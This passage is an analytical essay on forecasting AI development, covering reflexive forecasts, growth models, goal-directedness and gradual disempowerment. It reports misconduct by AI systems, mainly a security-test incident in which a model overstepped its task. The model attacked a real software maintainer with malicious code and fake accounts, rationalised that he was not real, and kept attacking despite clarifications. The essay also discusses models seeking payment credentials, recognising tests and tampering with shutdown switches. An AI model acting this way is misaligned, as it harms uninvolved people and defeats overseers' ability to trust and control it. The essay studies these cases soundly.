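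Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hasn't consistently talked as if AI's course were inevitable, as one would expect if such talk served companies as well as Davis thinks. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that people like him "could see clearly where the exponential was going". By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was calling for AI companies to slow down. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on what the builders choose to do.

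A critic can answer that Amodei's proposal to slow the race also serves his own interests. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning at the time. The suspicion may be fair, but it is hard to see how anyone could test it, because almost anything a chief executive could say would seem to raise it.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A reflexive prediction alters the event it predicts. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the example of a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, which leads depositors to withdraw their money and makes the bank fail. A prediction can also prevent the event, as when a warning of heavy traffic leads so many drivers to take another route that the road stays clear.

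Fisher and Severini think the belief in inevitable AI is self-fulfilling. Companies and governments that expect human-level AI have a strong reason to build it first. If its arrival does become inevitable, they argue, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, applies the same reasoning to pessimism, calling the belief in inevitable doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Yet in the same essay he describes humanity's passage through powerful AI as inevitable, and that belief could also be called self-fulfilling.

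It is often possible to publish a correct forecast of something that reacts to forecasts. Suppose the chance of a serious AI accident next year is 60% if nobody gives a warning, and that every 10 points in a published forecast prompt enough caution to lower the chance by 5 points. A published forecast of 60% would be wrong, because it would lower the chance to 30%, but a forecast of 40% would be right, because it would lower the chance to 40%. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that at least one forecast will remain correct after publication whenever the reaction varies continuously with the forecast.

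Now suppose that only one government reacts to the forecast. If the published chance of harm is 50% or more, the government halts all AI training and the actual chance drops to 5%. If the published chance is below 50%, it does nothing and the actual chance stays at 60%. Every number the forecaster could publish is therefore wrong. The only useful public forecast is a conditional one that gives the chance both with and without a halt, and the forecaster has to know the government's rule to write it.

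### Anthropic's expectation about itself

In November 2026 Anthropic made a forecast about something it largely controls. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic must "observe or expect" one year to bring as much progress as two years did at baseline. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. In a November 10 filing for its public share sale, Anthropic stated that it had now met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall pace of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In a document dated the day before, Anthropic said it believed its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

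Expectations are worth counting because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research that caused it is over. Earlier that month, Anthropic had admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

But Anthropic also decides when to train those future models and how much computing power to give them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe contrasted "I am going to be sick", a prediction based on evidence, with "I am going to take a walk", which expresses an intention based on reasons for walking. Anthropic's statement is probably part prediction and part intention, and outsiders can't separate the two. The filing doesn't specify which models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material Anthropic redacted.

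Within three weeks, Anthropic had changed part of the plan. It had intended to begin pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models in November. It postponed this until January to improve the models' alignment and protect them from theft, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). No safety or security incident had forced the delay, and nobody could have predicted it from benchmark trends.

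### One equation, four decisions

Some people at the leading companies want to go further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 24, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen sources described debates over whether to keep future frontier models internal and whether to train new ones at all. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

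Of the two proposals, only ending training would break the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. Withholding a model from the public leaves the loop running, at least while the company can pay for it, because the model can still do AI research inside the company.

The growth equation has a place for such a decision, though it is easy to miss. In the version that comes from Jones's model, capability A grows at the rate kA^r, and k stands for δ × C^λ, where C is the computing power that goes into research. So k is constant only for as long as somebody keeps C constant. Take λ as 0.75 and β as 0.5, which makes r 1.25, and let A start at 1 with k at 1 per year. With steady effort, A after t years is 1/(1 − t/4)⁴. Suppose that after exactly one year the people in charge choose among four courses:

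| Time | Continue | Pause for six weeks | Halve computing power | Halt for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 years | 16 | 12.8 | 7.6 | 3.2 |
| 3 years | 256 | 166 | 24 | 3.2 |
| A becomes infinite | at 4 years | six weeks later | at about 6 years | never |

The columns differ in C, which depends on what somebody wants. They have the same exponent, supply of ideas, research productivity and first-year data, so nobody could tell from that first year of data which column would follow.

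By the third year, the six-week pause lowers the company's capability by about a third, yet the company is still only six weeks behind where it would have been. Amodei calls such a delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay matters in the race between companies but hardly changes the date of a singularity. Because the companies are so close, one company's halt wouldn't flatten the curve for the whole field. If a rival three months behind carried on, the frontier would stand still for about three months and then move again at the rival's pace. The last column describes the field only if every leading company stops, and Amodei has asked Congress for a law to slow them all.

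A decision can also change how long each cycle of the loop takes. Constantin reports that after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving future models. If every company permanently followed such a rule, a loop that runs through new models could repeat at most 26 times a year. The loop would then fail Ord's Zeno condition and couldn't produce a strictly infinite singularity, though growth could still be very fast.

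### The mechanist's reply

A defender of causal explanation can accept the whole table, because somebody's intention changed C, C changed the curve, and both steps are ordinary causation. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the classic argument for counting intentions as causes in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). He held that a person's reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude towards some kind of result and a belief that the action will bring it about, and that this reason is a cause of the action.

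Donald Davidson's argument depends on what "because" means. An executive might have two reasons to delay a model, a worry about safety and a shortage of chips, either of which would justify the delay. If she delayed it because of safety, something must make that true. Having the reason can't be enough, since she had the other one as well. Davidson's answer is that the worry about safety caused her decision and the shortage didn't.

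Many philosophers at the time objected that wanting to do something can't cause a person to do it, because the two are too closely connected in meaning. He replied that this connection is between our descriptions of the wanting and the doing. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by its meaning alone, but the fire still had a cause.

So we can explain actions by human aims without giving up mechanism. But Donald Davidson also denied that we could refine our rough generalisations about reasons and actions into laws that give reliable predictions. People have many reasons at once, and we often learn which was strongest only from what they did. His argument lets a mechanist treat reasons as causes, but it doesn't provide a method of forecasting.

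The mechanist's second point is that large numbers of people are often predictable even when no single person is. Laplace noticed that the number of undeliverable letters in the Paris post hardly changed from year to year, although each resulted from one person's mistake. Suppose that 10,000 companies do AI research and that each has an independent 10% chance of stopping next year. About 1,000 will stop, almost certainly between 900 and 1,100. A forecaster can lower C by 10% without knowing the companies' reasons.

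Moore's law shows that a forecast can leave out the actors' purposes even when the actors aren't independent. The chip companies were all following one schedule, but their incentives to follow it were stable, so someone who extended the trend line would have forecast transistor counts well for decades.

With three companies of equal size, the same 10% gives a 73% chance that none of them stops and a 24% chance that exactly one does. Effort still falls by 10% on average, but the actual fall must be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If the three will stop only together, there is a 90% chance of the first column in the table and a 10% chance of the last, and the average of the two columns describes neither outcome.

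A small number of companies do frontier AI research, and few people make the decisions within each. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, and a trust generally elects the majority of the board.

The mechanist can still try to predict what these few will do from their incentives, and that has worked reasonably well. In September, days after Amodei called for a slowdown, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering a new release to counter OpenAI's momentum. Competition was a better guide to that than his essay. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the company's October filing to mean that recursive self-improvement was its core business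 plan and that it would not slow down unilaterally. A forecaster who relied on that interpretation would have expected pretraining to start in November.

The incentives had hardly changed by the end of that month, but the decision went the other way. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. A mechanist can rightly call the standard Anthropic will apply a cause like any other, but would have to find out what would satisfy the people who decide in order to forecast when training starts.

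## Predicting a more capable AI from its goals

Anthropic's executives are hard to predict, but they think in much the same way as the people trying to predict them. A machine far more intelligent than any forecaster might not. Vinge thought such a machine would make the future unpredictable, because anyone who could predict its next action would have to be as intelligent as it was. The best argument for including purposes in a forecast is that even if Vinge was right about what predicting the next action requires, it doesn't follow that the future is unpredictable.

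### Knowing the result without the moves

Yudkowsky gives the argument in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position he would guess the same move for either of them, the best one he could find himself. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't help him predict individual moves, but it does let him predict that the game will end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov.

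Predicting an agent's actions can be far harder than predicting the outcome. If a spectator has a 40% chance of guessing each of Kasparov's moves, the chance of guessing all of them in a forty-move game is about one in eight quadrillion. Yet if Kasparov is rated 400 Elo points above his opponent, the spectator can expect him to score about 91% of the available points.

In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any given junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. Some predictions about ordinary objects also skip the intermediate steps. If a coin showing heads is turned over once a minute, we can predict that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without imagining each step. But we can also use the same rule to work out that it will show tails at minute 37. From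 his friend's goal, Yudkowsky can predict the destination but not the route, wherever in the city they start.

Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, calls this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*. As an agent gets more intelligent than we are, we become less sure of its actions and more sure of their outcome. Arbital illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in a match in 1997. Suppose a forecaster puts odds on each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those odds. At every turn, the forecaster's odds are the same for both programs, but RandomBlue will probably blunder and lose, while Deep Blue will probably win. A move the forecaster thought unlikely is probably bad if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the move probably has a strength the forecaster missed.

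So knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win gives us information that the odds on its moves don't. A pinball's path is also unpredictable and its end predictable, but someone who knew the odds of every bounce could calculate, without assuming any goal, that the ball will drop into the hole.

This answers Vinge's claim that nothing can be said, but it depends on conditions that chess meets. The rules of chess define winning, and Deep Blue's programmers wrote that definition into the program. Yudkowsky has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the city. The goal must also be achievable, since even the best player can't win with a bare king. A forecaster who knows only that a future AI will be extremely capable doesn't know what it will try to do.

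### Dennett's three stances

Dennett described this way of predicting in 1971, also using a chess computer. He distinguished three stances we can take towards a thing. From the physical stance, we predict its behaviour using its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we predict that it will do what its makers designed it to do. We can use an alarm clock's settings to predict when it will ring, without knowing whether it contains springs or a chip. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to observe, and what it ought to want. Then we predict that it will do whatever is sensible given those beliefs and desires.

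Each of these stances makes prediction easier by assuming more than the one before. The design stance fails if the clock is broken, but a physicist could still predict that it will stay silent. The intentional stance fails if a chess program has a bug that makes it give away its queen, but a programmer who knows about the bug could predict the mistake.

Dennett thought that the intentional stance picks out something real and is more than a convenient fiction. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he argued that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a full list. Take a row of 1,000 dots that alternates between ten black and ten white, except that ten of the dots are the wrong colour. A full list needs 1,000 binary digits. Stating the rule and the positions of the ten exceptions takes little more than 100. The rule alone gets 99% of the dots right, so the pattern is there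 even though it is imperfect.

Daniel Dennett thought beliefs and desires were patterns in behaviour. He imagined Martians who could predict everything on Earth from physics. They watch as a woman learns by telephone that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner and will buy wine on the way. A human watching with them predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. The Martians can reach the same prediction through an immense calculation. But unless they adopt the intentional stance, which explains behaviour by beliefs and desires, they would miss that the car would also have arrived by many other routes.

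For Dennett, anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs and desires. An agent purpose, in the stricter sense, is a goal that the system represents and acts on. The difference may not matter to a forecaster in familiar conditions. But a system that represents a goal and one with a large set of well-adapted habits could behave the same way for years, then differently in unfamiliar conditions such as those of the singularity.

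### Skill does not settle the goal

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph. If the thesis is right, a forecaster can't assume that a more intelligent machine will automatically have good goals, and so has to ask what its goals are.

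*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives one argument for the thesis. It begins with the premise that there is a single good standard for predictions. The standard must be chosen carefully, because paying forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to what happened would reward overconfidence. If rain has an 80% chance, an honest forecaster earns 0.68 on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while one who always claims to be certain of rain earns 0.8. Scoring by the logarithm of the probability removes this reward, because the forecaster who claims certainty receives an infinite penalty the first time it stays dry. Forecasters then do best by reporting the probabilities they believe, and those with the same information will tend to agree more as they improve.

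The second premise is that acting well requires a ranking of outcomes as well as accurate predictions. If Alice loves pineapple on pizza and Bob hates it, they can agree about what is in every pizza box and still choose different boxes. A theorem by von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern generalizes this. Roughly, any agent whose choices don't waste its resources behaves as if it had a set of beliefs and a "utility function", which measures how much it values each outcome. The evidence constrains the beliefs, but the theorem doesn't restrict which outcomes the agent values, so getting better at prediction doesn't determine how the agent ranks them.

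Followers of Kant can reject the second premise. In their view, a fully rational being would recognise what is morally right and be moved to do it, so intelligence above some level would bring good goals. Chalmers takes this possibility seriously in his 2010 paper. But a forecaster would need grounds for believing it, and a machine might understand what people mean by "wrong" without caring whether its own actions are wrong.

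The thesis is also weaker than some people suppose. It covers only which combinations are possible, and whether a dangerous one is likely depends on how people build the machines.

Small differences in the goal can still matter a great deal. In 2022 researchers at a drug-discovery company reported reversing one preference in their software, which normally penalised molecules that it predicted would be toxic. When they rewarded predicted toxicity instead, the software in under six hours proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, with the same skill, speed and hardware as before.

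Suppose two AI systems have identical growth curves and are both very good at finding weaknesses in other people's software. One tells hospitals about the weaknesses and helps repair them, and the other uses them to lock the hospitals out of their records. Measuring the systems' capability, however accurately, would not distinguish them.

As with human aims, a mechanist can count the difference as a cause, but a causal forecast of what happens to people must then include whatever plays the role of the goal. In the drug software, that was the scoring rule, which anyone with access to the program could have read. This is harder with a trained neural network, which has no line of code where anyone could look up the goal.

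### Means that serve most goals

There may be a way to forecast without knowing the goal. If we found a huge alien machine, Arbital suggests, we might recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electricity, even if we had no idea what the electricity was for. We can sometimes be surer of an agent's means than of its ends. The thesis of instrumental convergence, which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out in 2008 and Bostrom developed, applies this to advanced AI. It holds that very different goals would lead capable systems to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The argument needs four premises:

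1. The system has a goal about how the world should be, and has not finished achieving it.
2. Continued operation, money, computing power and similar means help with nearly all goals of this kind.
3. The system is capable enough to recognise these means and obtain them.
4. Nothing else that it values outweighs the advantage of obtaining them.

A simple count supports the second premise. Suppose that being switched off leads to one outcome and staying on leaves three others open. If the system is equally likely to prefer any of the four, staying on is better for three quarters of the possible goals. With 99 outcomes open, it is better for 99%. In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues proved theorems along these lines for idealised agents. However, engineers don't choose an AI system's goals at random, and training might produce one of the minority of goals for which being switched off is better.

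A robot fetching coffee, an example that the computer scientist Stuart Russell made popular, can be used to test the fourth premise. The robot has a 90% chance of success if it keeps running, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. Disabling the switch therefore raises its chance of success from 72% to 90%. If the robot values the coffee at 1, it will leave the switch alone as long as it assigns tampering a penalty of more than 0.18. If its designers raise the value of the coffee to 100 and forget to raise the penalty, it will disable the switch. So a modest reluctance to tamper is enough to block the conclusion, but only if it increases in proportion to how much the system values success.

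I would most want evidence for the first premise. A system whose only goal is to finish this afternoon's task has no reason to survive for long or accumulate money, but it may still need resources to finish. Anthropic describes a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5, working on a security exercise, needed an email address, which required a phone number, which cost money. The model tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider. It was seeking resources to complete an assigned task, which is a small version of what the thesis predicts and doesn't require a general desire for power.

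### What training leaves behind

A mechanist can object that present AI systems may not have goals of the kind these predictions assume. Reinforcement learning adjusts the connections in a network so that whatever led to reward becomes more likely in similar situations. It does not give the network the aim of getting reward. Turner therefore argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we should think of reward as shaping the network's tendencies, and should not assume that the finished system will want it.

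An experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2022) shows how this can mislead a forecaster. They trained an AI agent to play a game in which a coin was always at the far right of the level, rewarding it for reaching the coin, and it became good at doing so. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the right-hand end, avoiding obstacles on the way. Nobody could have told from its success during training that it was learning to go right rather than to reach the coin.

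Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this type of difficulty to argue against forecasting from goals at all. Someone who predicts an AI's behaviour from its utility function must say what that function is, and they consider three possibilities. It could be a summary of what the system tends to do, as when we say that rabbits desire carrots because they tend to eat them, but then using it to predict the system's behaviour is circular. It could be something the system learned in training, but then nobody knows what it learned. A robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze might have learned to like red, and might start painting the floor red once it has access to paint. Or engineers could have written the function into the system directly, which would solve the problem, but they regard this as a technological fantasy.

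The charge of circularity seems too strong. If we infer a goal from what a system did last year and use it to predict what it will do in a new situation, the prediction can fail, so it isn't empty. We do this with people all the time. Arbital recommends roughly the same procedure of looking for a short description of what an agent's past actions brought about and expecting more of it. The objection about learned goals is harder to answer, because both "get the coin" and "go right" were short descriptions of everything the game-playing agent had done.

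They also argue that highly intelligent systems are unpredictable in principle. If a simple procedure could predict whether an AI's deliberations would lead to harm, the AI could run it on itself and know its decision before weighing the reasons, which they think no intelligent being can do with certainty. But forecasters rarely need certainty. The friend driving to the airport knows quite well where he will end up before he has thought about which turns to take.

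### Measuring goals in language models

Researchers have started to measure how far AI systems act on goals. One difficulty is separating a lack of motivation from a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score compares a model's result with the result it could have got by using its abilities fully:

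goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (full-ability result − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring the blocks with an unreliable ruler, as many times as it chooses. Suppose random choices give a 15 cm tower on average, and the model's accuracy when it only has to measure blocks suggests it could build one of 17 cm. If it builds a 16 cm tower, halfway between the two, it scores 0.5. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

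Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested in spring 2025 fell short of the full score of 1. They often took too few measurements, even though the tasks involved at most five blocks. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. But each model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that it measures a real property of the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, among the newest models tested, came closest to 1. All the models tested are now several generations old.

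A high score isn't necessarily good. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles require people to limit how they pursue their goals, such as by not committing fraud to make money.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also examined a model's internal representations. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, to navigate a grid to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Judged by these results alone, it seems to be an agent that understands how means serve ends.

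With the door removed and the key left in place, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Another grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in about 67% of runs, whereas an indifferent agent would do so in about half. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without the key. The model seems to have picked up the habit of collecting keys from the games and stories that language models learn from, where a key is usually worth having.

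But the model also seems to represent its goal. Arghal and colleagues trained simple decoders on its internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, with approximate positions for the model and the goal square. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. This is some evidence of an agent purpose in the strict sense alongside the habit, at least for a small model in a small world.

Others have tried to measure what models prefer when nobody has given them a task. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether the choices fitted one ranking. For example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Larger models were more consistent. However, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that small changes in how they presented a question could shift models' stated preferences. Both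 results concern what models choose when asked, but a forecaster wants to know what they will do in the middle of a long job.

### The UK institute's study

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tested Claude Mythos 5 on a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

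The institute had set up the exercise incorrectly. Cyber Daily reports that the task had no apparent solution, and that the institute thought this had led the models to use more transgressive methods. In its written reasoning, the model called the maintainer a "persona", as if he were a character in the exercise. So the obvious explanation was that the model had made an honest mistake.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. When a model's working record gets too long, the software replaces it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they either let the model carry on in a simulated environment, where it could do no damage, or asked it directly about the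 maintainer and the limits of its task.

With about four clarifications, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but its conduct didn't change. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

An honest mistake should have disappeared as the evidence came in. The model probably didn't fail to understand the evidence either, since it understood well enough when asked. Five other recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI showed a similar gap when the researchers asked whether an attack would cause harm. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5, so part of the result depends on how the question was worded.

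When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking he wasn't. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers have one. In 12% it took dates in 2026 as a sign that the world was fake, though the year was 2026. The researchers catalogued 15 such arguments, and all supported the conclusion that would allow the attack to go ahead. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

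This complicates the division between predicting and steering. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they were sour anyway. *If Anyone Builds It* treats the fox as an inefficient mind, whose beliefs are influenced by what it can get. Something similar seems to have happened to Mythos 5. A forecaster who takes the intentional stance assumes that a system has the beliefs it ought to have, given its evidence. That assumption would have led to the wrong prediction here, because the evidence had little effect on what the model did.

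Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same general type. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and what its reasoning gave as the main reason when it held back:

| Model | Attempted an attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of bounds or harmful |
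| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Two models never attempted an attack, but their reasons, given in the right-hand column, support different forecasts. A model that held back because it couldn't find a way might attack once it is more capable. OpenAI's next two models in the table attacked more often, and Mythos 5 attacked more often than the less capable Opus 4.8. Someone who knew only that GPT-5.5's rate was 0% would have had no reason to expect this. The evidence for the reasons is weak, though, because it comes from the models' own reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's behavior is also hard to interpret because it usually stated that the results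 it was getting were fabricated.

### A goal or a learned habit?

Psychologists distinguish goals from habits by whether behaviour changes when the value of its outcome changes. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then lets it eat as much of that food as it wants. A rat that was pressing to get the food will then stop, while one that was pressing out of habit will carry on for a while.

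The 16 clarifications come close to being such a test. They should have made the attack less attractive to a system that wanted to avoid harm, and also to one that cared only about the protected data, since attacking someone unconnected with the exercise was unlikely to get that data. The model continued anyway, which looks like habit. But a system with no other leads might try even an unlikely route, so the test isn't conclusive.

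On the other hand, a simple habit can't explain making fake accounts, writing disguised code and trying another method when the first one fails. This behavior is highly persistent and plastic. Knowing Mythos 5's goal helps a great deal in predicting what it will do when one method is blocked.

The best description I can find combines mechanism and purpose. The model seems to have a learned habit of persisting with whatever task it has, and it does so by goal-directed means. The goal comes from the person who sets the task and apparently ends when the task does. Anthropic studied four other incidents involving its models and found no evidence of "goals beyond the assigned task" and no attempts to evade oversight. If that is typical, the first premise of instrumental convergence holds within a task but, as far as anyone has seen, not between tasks. This is less reassuring for a year-long project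 than for an afternoon's work, and AI developers are giving their systems steadily longer projects.

A mechanist would replace this description with an account of how training produced the habit. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models whose reasoning reaches conclusions that let them finish the task. Anthropic, which has access to the training data, looked for the cause of similar reasoning in another Mythos 5 incident. It found examples during reinforcement learning, but they didn't become more common as training went on, and it couldn't identify a single root cause. More alignment training did reduce the problem. So for now, even Anthropic has to describe the behaviour largely in terms of what the model was trying to do.

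No one used the model's goals to predict the incident, either. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misconduct this serious, and Cyber Daily quotes the institute as saying it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told not to use such methods. People had been relying on the forecast that a model which says attacks on strangers are wrong won't carry them out.

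The low rates for the newer Claude models are open to a similar doubt. The possibility of an alignment test appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, but much more often in the reasoning of the newer Claude models. Opus 5.5 may have made no attacks because training improved its behaviour or because it recognised the test, and only the first explanation would predict good behaviour outside the laboratory.

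## Outcomes that no one intends

Even if every future AI system always did exactly what its user asked, people could still end up with little say over their own societies. Drivers who are all trying to get home can create a traffic jam that none of them wants. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future in a similar way, without any machine seizing power or anyone deciding to hand it over.

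### Why institutions serve people

Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think they also do so because they can't run without people, a reason that is easier to overlook and may matter even more. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of national output for over a century. Someone who buys a coffee mostly has the money for it because somebody needs her work.

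States need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed states to be more responsive to their citizens. Even a dictator depends on police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. In culture, an ideology that destroys its believers tends to die out with them, which limits the harm it can do.

The next step in the argument is that AI removes the need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to do the rest. AI that could do nearly all mental work would leave them much less to do. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would lose little revenue if its citizens were poor or badly educated, and machine police wouldn't refuse an order out of sympathy. An ideology that AI systems could spread by themselves could survive without human believers.

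Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to competitors that don't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one institution could make up for the failure of another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people would have enough to eat, but the state they relied on would no longer need them.

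In the milder outcome, society would be rich but people would have little influence over it. In the more extreme one, AI-run industries would outbid people for land and energy until some people couldn't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction, even if every AI system always followed its instructions.

The best historical evidence for this argument comes from "rentier states", which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue rather than taxes, and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Norway is a partial counterexample. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive when a state needs its people's taxes less. But Norway still needs its people's labor, and the argument is about a state that would not need it.

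### Two firms that would rather keep oversight

A small example shows how competition can produce a result that none of the competitors wants. Two insurance firms use AI to decide claims, and both would like a person to check each decision. Together they make $100 million a year. If they have the same policy, they make $50 million each. If only one drops the checks, its service becomes faster and cheaper, and it makes $70 million while the other makes $30 million. Suppose each firm values keeping the checks as much as $10 million of profit. The table gives the total value to a firm, in millions of dollars:

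| | Rival keeps the checks | Rival drops the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the checks | 60 | 40 |
| Firm drops the checks | 70 | 50 |

A firm gains $10 million by dropping the checks, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore drop them and end up with $50 million each, although each would have had $60 million if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Neither firm aims at a world without human oversight, but their aims still affect the result. They would keep the checks if they valued them at more than $20 million, if a regulator fined any firm more than $10 million for dropping them, or if dropping them shifted only $5 million of profit between the firms instead of $20 million. The argument therefore depends on how much business firms lose by keeping human oversight. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect a large loss, such as the speed of AI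 decisions, but they don't measure it. Some customers might even pay more for a human check.

The same thing can happen without anyone weighing up profits. Suppose one firm will never give up its checks, the other never had any, and the first loses 10% of its customers to the second every year. The first firm's market share falls from 50% to about 17% in ten years. Human oversight becomes much rarer, though neither firm changes its policy.

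### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies this kind of reasoning to the AI systems themselves. He uses three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

1. Variation: individuals differ from one another.
2. Retention: later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

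AI systems meet all three conditions. Companies adapt them to different jobs, build new models from the data and designs of old ones, and copy whatever sells. But the conditions are easy to meet, even for harmless technologies. Hendrycks's own example of evolution outside biology is the web browser, where Chrome spread and Internet Explorer died out.

The alarming conclusion comes from Hendrycks's further claim that selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads a system at others' expense. Such behaviour doesn't require a selfish intention. Male lions, for example, kill cubs fathered by other males, which lets them mate sooner with the mother, and they needn't know anything about heredity. Similarly, he expects an AI agent instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" to outperform one that must never break it, because the first agent has more options.

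Suppose 1% of the AI agents in use tend to embed themselves in their users' payroll and billing systems, which makes them hard to remove. At each round of upgrades, companies replace 30% of the ordinary agents but only 10% of the embedded ones, and they fill the gaps with copies of agents picked at random from the survivors. The ratio of embedded agents to ordinary ones then rises by about 29% a round. After 19 rounds, most agents are embedded, even though nobody ever preferred them.

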